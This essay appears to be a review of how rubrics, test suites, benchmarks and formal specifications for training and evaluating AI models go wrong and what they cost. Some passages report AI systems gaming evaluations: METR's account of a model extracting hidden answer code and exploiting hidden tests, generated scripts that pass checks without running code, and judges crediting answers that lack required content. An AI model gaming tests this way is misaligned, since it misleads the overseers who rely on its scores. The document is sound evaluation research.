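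The most used criterion, the one about identifying the right person or thing first, scored attempts at 101 questions. With eight attempts per question, it scored about 800 attempts, compared with eight for a criterion used for only one question. But those 101 questions were about 5 percent of the questions in a short training run of 60 steps with 32 questions each.

The most-used 5 percent of criteria accounted for 20 percent of all scoring, and the most-used 20 percent accounted for 44 percent. Liu and colleagues first present this concentration as a sign that a core of good criteria emerged, but in their appendix they attribute it to the selection rule, which favors criteria with high correlations. That rule would produce some concentration even if the criteria were nearly equal in quality.

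ARBOR beat the answer-only reward when it merged drafts in batches of 4, 8 or 16, and did best with 8. Performance dropped with batches of 32, which the paper attributes to criteria lagging behind the policy. Larger batches also leave the pool empty for longer at the start, when training has only the ordinary reward, and in a 60-step run that could account for part of the drop. The paper does not test a pool that stops changing once it is full, so how much retirement contributes is unknown.

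All the experiments use one kind of task, answering questions with a single search tool, and only 2,000 training questions. The results also depend on an outside model that drafts, merges and applies the criteria. That model also judged the final answers, but the gains over the answer-only reward were nearly the same when a model from another company was the judge.

ARBOR also tests validity against reference answers. The criteria for searching well are shared across questions, but someone must still supply a reference answer for each one. In a field without reference answers, the system would need other evidence that a criterion still rewards good work.

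### Revising the wording and keeping the requirement

According to Liu and colleagues, DR Tulu and several other systems also revise rubrics during training, but separately for each query. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) start from rubrics for individual medical prompts and update them between stages of training. They do this because a rubric can stop measuring quality while the reward keeps rising.

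The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with fixed rubrics. The reward rose, but on separate test questions a panel of three stronger judges found that the model met fewer of the criteria. The training judges gave credit for things the answers did not contain. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marked the criterion as met.

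Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and removed everything needed to meet a particular criterion. One judge still gave credit 82.0 percent of the time, and a newer judge did so 69.8 percent of the time. Training can reinforce such answers, as it does other false positives.

MetaRubric changes the rubric in two ways after each stage. It groups criteria by importance and by whether they depend on a particular fact in the prompt, such as the patient's age. It then gives more weight to the groups that the policy fails most:

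```
new adjustment  =  old adjustment + step x (group's failure rate - average failure rate)
weight          =  base weight x exp(adjustment)
```

Suppose the policy fails one group of criteria 10 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time, and the step is 0.5. The average failure rate is 30 percent, so the first group's weight falls by about 10 percent and the second's rises by about 11 percent. Limits on the adjustments prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

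A criterion that the policy has mastered therefore stays in the reward with less weight. ARBOR would remove it, and the policy could then lose the skill without penalty unless the answers also got worse. But keeping the criterion means the judge must go on applying it to answers that nearly always pass.

The second change is to the wording. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", which is harder to satisfy with a general remark. Because the revisions draw on the policy's own answers, they could gradually redefine success as whatever the policy already does. MetaRubric guards against this by keeping the original rubric's meaning and accepting a revision only if the new wording agrees better with reference judgments on separate cases and passes a review of its meaning. The reference judgments add to the work of maintaining the rubric.

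On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than training with a static judge. On the harder part of HealthBench, its advantage was about 2.5 to 3.2 points. The system also requires evidence in the answer before giving credit and adds a separate reward for stating relevant facts, so these gains do not isolate the effect of revising the rubric.

### Benchmarks that stay correct but stop ranking models

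The fourth tier of FrontierMath stopped distinguishing between leading models after about 14 months. The news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Graders can still use the answers to check a proposed solution as well as before, but not to tell which of two leading models is better at mathematics if both solve nearly every problem.

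ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve, began with the opposite problem, because scores were so low that they barely separated one model from another. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best leading model scored 0.50 percent at the release in March 2026. By July, the best score was 30.16 percent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software for running models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. How much room for improvement the tasks left therefore depended on the software used to run the model.

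Changing how a test is run can also help it distinguish between models again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews several ways to do this. One is to limit the budget for each task. In one evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute needed a limit of 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate its measure of difficulty. Another is to compare the cost of reaching a fixed score with each model. If two models solve every problem, one at $2 per problem and the other at $20, the old tests still distinguish them.

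Either method extends a suite's life without new specification work, but it changes what the suite measures. Under a spending limit, the suite measures what a model can do cheaply, so someone worried about the most a model can do needs harder tasks.

### METR's task suite in 2026

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people take on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

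The longer tasks made the estimates for recent models more precise, but only briefly. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how steeply its success rate is assumed to fall on even longer ones. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of 16-hour tasks, or odds of 9 to 1. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, its success rate falls to 50 percent at 144 hours. If the odds fall to a third with each doubling, it does so at 64 hours. With few longer tasks, METR has little evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

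An agent can also average near 50 percent success while getting mixed results on only a minority of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If a lab trained that agent on these tasks, only the remaining third would be likely to produce groups of attempts with both successes and failures.

Running the suite on a new model also takes work. METR estimates that the runs themselves should take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Some tasks need repairs, and several people review runs that might involve cheating. That work recurs with each new model, so it does not amortize over models the way writing the tasks does.

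When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software, which made the verdicts doubtful. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

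| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overestimates a model that could not have. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. To settle the question, METR would have to close the gaps and run those tasks again.

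METR still concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others, but it relied on benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The suite thus had two separate problems by the middle of 2026. Longer tasks would help with the 16-hour limit, and better protection of the hidden tests would help prevent dishonest passes, but neither change would solve the other problem.

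Even if every verdict is right, the scale that combines them can mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

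The suite may also not represent real work well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks with automatic pass-or-fail checks favor tidy tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. This mismatch becomes a problem when readers use the results to predict something the tasks were never meant to cover, but it isn't ageing, because the tasks have not changed.

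METR updated the measure again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

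That task discriminates between models and people, but an expert has to judge each design. A saturated test suite can often check another thousand candidates at almost no cost, while its replacement may need a person's time for every one. If most of the tasks that models still fail lack an automatic check, restoring discrimination will raise both *f* and the cost per check.

### Keeping a saturated test as a regression check

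Developers rerun old tests after each change because a new failure may indicate a regression, which is a fault in something that used to work. Bun's developers relied on this when they moved to Rust. The tests are already written, so the only further work is running them and keeping them valid.

Suppose a company keeps 500 retired tasks and runs each new version of its model on them once, at 10 cents per task, or $50 in total. If one version in fifty has a serious fault that would cost $20,000, and the old tasks catch half of these faults, each rerun saves $200 on average. The tasks can therefore be worth keeping even if they no longer help anyone choose between two good models.

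The results are harder to interpret for a language model than for an ordinary program. A program usually gives the same result every time, so one new failure deserves attention. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails about five of the 500 tasks on average, but might fail two or eight in a given run. If its failure rate doubled, it would fail about ten, and a single run could easily miss the change. Running each task six times would cost $300 instead of $50, but the change would be clear, with about 30 failures before and 60 after.

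Faulty tests limit how precisely the company can measure reliability. If five of the 500 tasks reject every correct answer, even a perfect model scores 99 percent, so the company cannot tell whether a model is 99 or 99.9 percent reliable. METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it does not report time horizons at 99 percent success.

A regression check doesn't need to discriminate between models, but it must still be valid. A model that has memorized the answers may keep passing after losing the ability the tests were meant to measure. An outdated test can also raise a false alarm. If the company with the Swedish surnames corrects its sorting program, the corrected program will fail the old postcondition and be counted as a regression.

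## Having models write the specifications

If a model could write a good specification for each new task for a few dollars, the per-task cost *f* would be low, so labs would have less need to share specifications between tasks. Models now write tests, rubrics and formal specifications cheaply. Finding out which ones are right is harder, and most methods for doing so rely on work people have already done.

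### Tests from merged code changes

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned GitHub pull requests into 807,693 programming tasks. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and many contain both a fix and tests for it. A language model separates the fix from the tests. An agent then restores the project to its state before the fix, adds the tests, installs the software the project needs and writes a script that reports pass or fail.

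The script must fail on the code without the fix and pass on the code with it. If it doesn't, the agent revises it and tries again. On a held-out set of pull requests, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6 to 94 percent.

Some scripts meet this condition without running the project's code. For a Scala project, one script only searched the source files for text that the fix had added. A model that writes a specification can evidently game the check on it, much as a policy games the specification itself. A model therefore reads each script and rejects such shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that told the two versions apart for 85.0 percent of 320 pull requests, or 77.8 percent after excluding the shortcuts.

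The pipeline's own builder model had a smaller gap, from 82.5 to 78.4 percent. It learned from attempts that had passed the shortcut filter, so it may have partly learned to write scripts that the filter doesn't catch. In the full pipeline, the same model splits the changes, writes the scripts and looks for shortcuts.

People had already done much of the specification work by reporting the problems, fixing them and usually writing the tests. Chen and colleagues started with 33.3 million pull requests and kept about a million, discarding any without tests. The agent can write a new test when the existing ones are hard to run, but it still needs the human fix to validate it. The pipeline therefore suits training, where a solved problem is still useful, but it can't specify a feature that nobody has built.

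### Whether the tests match the request

A test that fails before a fix and passes after it may still reject other correct fixes. The Pylint test that imported an unmentioned function would meet this condition, because the function did not exist until the original fix added it. *The Verification Horizon*, which uses tasks from SWE-Universe, acknowledges that meeting the condition does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction.

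To look for such mismatches, the Qwen team built a judge, an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. The judge then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to follow and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. The team compared these decisions with human labels. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that people agreed with, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved.

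| Version of the judge | Clear instruction: precision, recall | Matching tests: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3%, 92.2% | 74.0%, 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5%, 92.2% | 73.5%, 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2%, 89.6% | 72.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples | 100%, 85.7% | 78.7%, 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples and the real fix | 100%, 83.1% | 75.9%, 87.2% |

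The judge was nearly always right when it called an instruction clear, but when it said the tests matched the instruction, it was wrong 21 to 27 percent of the time. Judging the match is harder because the judge has to work out from the code which behavior the tests cover. Seeing the real fix helped it recognize more of the matching tests, but its precision fell slightly. The recall figures for matching tests all correspond to whole numbers out of 47, so the versions may differ by only a few tasks.

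An imperfect judge can still improve training. Bad tasks, which waste rollouts, were much more common among those the team's model never solved. After the team removed the tasks the judge had rejected, training gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. A training run can tolerate some bad tasks among many good ones, but someone who relies on a single test suite to accept a program doesn't have that protection.

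### Rubrics from preferences and from research

Open-ended questions have no merged fix to validate a rubric against, so *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A language model receives the prompt, both answers and the preference, and writes criteria that would explain the preference. Some are hard rules taken from the prompt, and others are general principles such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair with the rubric, and the pipeline discards the rubric if the model picks the worse answer.

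This filter removes rubrics that mislead the judge, but it can let useless ones through. If the judge would pick the better answer 70 percent of the time without a rubric, about 70 percent of irrelevant rubrics would pass.

Some of the preferences come from automated methods rather than from people who read the answers. For science and medical prompts, the researchers generated answers with several models and ranked them with two reward models, which are trained to score answers. For some prompts with precise instructions, automatic checks decided which answer was better. In these cases, the rubric can be no more reliable than the reward models or checks used in place of human judgment.

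*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses no preferences. For each prompt, an agent searches the web for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, and a model turns the findings into yes-or-no criteria. One example criterion forbids a false claim about how the running time of standard attention, a component of language models, grows with the length of the text. The human information comes from the web pages, which can supply some of what a reference answer did in Rubrics as Rewards, where it helped a model write better criteria.

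The agent must research every prompt separately. In the main experiments, the policy wrote four answers to each prompt on each of five passes, so each rubric scored only about 20 answers per training stage, too few to make the cost of the research negligible.

To avoid paying for an outside model, Mei and colleagues also let the policy research and write the rubrics for its own next stage of training. After one stage, it did better on expert reasoning benchmarks than a policy trained with rubrics from GPT-5, but it lost ground on research tasks. Two more stages recovered much of that loss. The reasoning benchmarks have their own answer keys, so the policy was not just learning to satisfy its own criteria. But three stages on the same 1,000 prompts are a short test. If the policy has learned something false and never checks it, the error can shape both the answer and the rubric that rewards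 it.

### When a generated rubric misleads the judge

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether self-written rubrics help a reward model choose the better of two answers. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges and gave each a rubric written by the model it was built from. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0 to 52.8 percent for the judge based on Tulu 3 and rose from 74.7 to 75.6 percent for the one based on Qwen3.

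These small averages combine large effects in both directions. For each of 300 difficult comparisons, the researchers had GPT-5 grade several rubrics, then tested the judges with good and bad rubrics separately.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one. Some of the difference therefore comes from how it chose them, but a bad rubric can still be worse than no rubric.

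C2 trains the judge to recognize bad rubrics. For each of about 5,000 comparisons with a known preference, the base model writes 16 rubrics. The method measures how each one changes the judge's margin:

```
margin  =  log(probability of the preferred answer) - log(probability of the other answer)
```

Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a 60 percent chance without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 80 percent (a margin of 1.39) counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 30 percent (a margin of −0.85) counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers it only to 55 percent is neither, because the judge still picks the preferred answer. C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each comparison.

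The rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics. The judge learns to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before it decides, and in use it starts again without any rubric it labels misleading. Average accuracy rose to 58.3 percent for Tulu 3 and 78.5 percent for Qwen3. When nine in ten rubrics were bad, C2's Qwen3 judge was still right 70 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary one. Leaving the misleading examples out of training lowered accuracy more than any other change the researchers tried.

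C2 needed no human-written criteria, but it needed a preference label for every training example to determine which rubrics were helpful. The model that writes the rubrics takes both answers as input, so every new pair needs a new rubric and little can be reused across candidates. The procedure uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as judging without a rubric.

### Reusing the writer instead of the rubric

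A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone can produce one rubric for all the answers to that prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train such a rubric writer together with a judge, in a system called Rubric-ARM. They alternate between two phases, first holding the writer fixed and rewarding the judge for picking the preferred answer, then holding the judge fixed and rewarding the writer when its rubric leads the judge to that answer.

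The reusable part is therefore the trained model that writes the rubrics. Xu and colleagues call it an "amortized variational distribution", a statistical term for a model that learns to estimate something hidden in any new case without working out each case from scratch. Here, the hidden thing is the criteria behind a preference. In the cost model, the preference data and the training belong to the shared cost *S*, while *f* is the computation for one short rubric. Writing rubrics for 100 test prompts and judging the answers took 33.5 seconds in total.

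One prompt asked whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. The writer's first rule required the answer to address thumb wars directly. Using that rule, the judge rejected an answer about armed conflict that had misled another judge.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 percent on a set of judge benchmarks. The OpenRubrics writer and judge, trained separately on examples, averaged 70.1 percent, and the untrained base model averaged 58.9 percent. On creative and other writing, which was not in the training data, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 percent and the OpenRubrics system 60.3 percent. The trained writer remained useful on new kinds of prompts, but the judge's verdicts there were often wrong. Improving them would probably require preference data from the new field, and the cost of collecting it would again be shared if enough prompts came from that field.

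The reward also depends only on whether this particular judge chooses correctly when using the rubric, so a false or incomplete rubric can still be rewarded. A lab that changes the judge may have to retrain the model that writes the rubrics.

### Formal specifications that are too weak or too strong

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in formal specifications. They gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and asked for specifications in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Each specification had a precondition defining the valid inputs and a postcondition for the outputs.

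In one of their illustrations, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. For the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the answer is 1, counting from zero. A postcondition that accepts any position containing 20 is too weak, because it also accepts 3. One that always requires a position in the list is too strong, because it rejects −1, the correct answer when the number is missing.

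The researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and wrong outputs. Much of this test data came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions. The table shows how three models did with a budget of $2.50 per problem.

| Model | Passed every test | Failed on something valid | Failed only by being too weak |
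|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 23.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 41.3% | 7.6% |

The third column includes specifications that did not compile, and some of its specifications were also too weak. Without the invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have appeared to succeed 76.6 percent of the time.

Writing the specification was often harder for that model than writing the program. It got the specification wrong on 187 problems, but solved 153 of those in Python. This fits the objection that writing the specification may be most of the work, although the gap may also reflect that Verus is much less common than Python. Newer models may make fewer errors.

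At $2.50 per attempt, Gemini's correct specifications cost at most $3.21 each. But a user gets that price only if they can tell which ones are correct. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong. If it had also approved all of its roughly 336 correct ones, about one in eight approved specifications would have been wrong.

### Who checks the checker

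A program that checks specifications needs its own standard, which can also be wrong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *VerusEval*, a study of models that wrote Verus specifications for Rust programs, along with proofs that the programs met them. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results they analyzed, which means that each program met the specification written for it. One of these specifications, for a function that finds the shortest list in a collection, required the right length but not that the list come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would therefore accept [9].

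Only 42.3 percent of the accepted results also passed three further checks: that the specification was not empty, that it classified examples correctly, and that Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. The true share of good specifications may be higher, because a failed proof does not show that two specifications differ. Wang and colleagues also selected 61 of the 762 reference specifications for review and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one of these references, Verus proved equivalence for 10 of the 11 results that had failed against it.

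Using a reference for each task does not avoid *f*, because somebody has to write it, but one checker can test a general property on every task. *DafnyCert* (2026) tests such a property for specifications in Dafny, another language with built-in verification. It calls a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it and still give different outputs for some input, and strong otherwise. For either verdict, it produces evidence that Dafny's own tools can check, so users don't have to trust the tools that found it.

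A strong specification can still be wrong, such as a postcondition that requires descending order when the user wants ascending order. Sometimes a weak one is correct, as when two lists tie for the shortest and either will do. The shared checker can find the ambiguity, but deciding whether it is intended requires human judgment or other evidence.

A shared checker replaces per-task work when the property it checks is general, or when evidence about each task already exists, such as a merged fix or a recorded preference. There must also be enough tasks to spread the cost of building it. Suppose generating a specification costs $3, checking it automatically costs $2, and building and testing the checker costs $20,000. Each specification costs $7 if the lab has 10,000 tasks of the same kind, but $205 if it has 100.

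Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the remaining errors. Suppose people charge $500 per specification and get 5 percent wrong, while 25 percent of the $7 model-written specifications that pass the checker are wrong. The model-written ones are the better choice unless a wrong specification costs more than about $2,500. That is close to the $2,400 of compute that Erdil and colleagues expected a lab to spend on one task, and far above the dollar or so that DeepSeek spent on each question. If the specification decides which programs a company ships, one mistake could easily cost more. The 5 percent error rate assumed for people is also optimistic, given how many flaws the benchmark audits found.

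Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If 20 percent of specifications are wrong and a checker misses a tenth of those, 2 percent of all tasks end up with a wrong specification that passes. A second, independent checker with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.2 percent. But if both checkers misread an instruction in the same way as the writer, the second adds nothing. In the Qwen team's tests, increasing the votes from three to five did not raise the judge's precision on matching tests. Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own.

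The danger is greatest when the policy, the specification writer and the checker are the same model or closely related models. The wrong answers that pass the check are then likely to be ones the policy already gives often, which training can easily amplify. Evidence from outside the model, such as a program failing on a competitor's input, is not affected by the model's misunderstandings.

People can also check a random sample of the approved specifications, and the sample need not grow with the number of tasks. If a quarter are wrong, reviewing 400 would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of that share, whether the lab has 10,000 specifications or 800,000. At $100 per review, this would cost $4 per specification for the smaller collection and 5 cents for the larger. The lab can use the estimate to judge whether the whole collection is good enough to use, but not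 to find the wrong specifications outside the sample.
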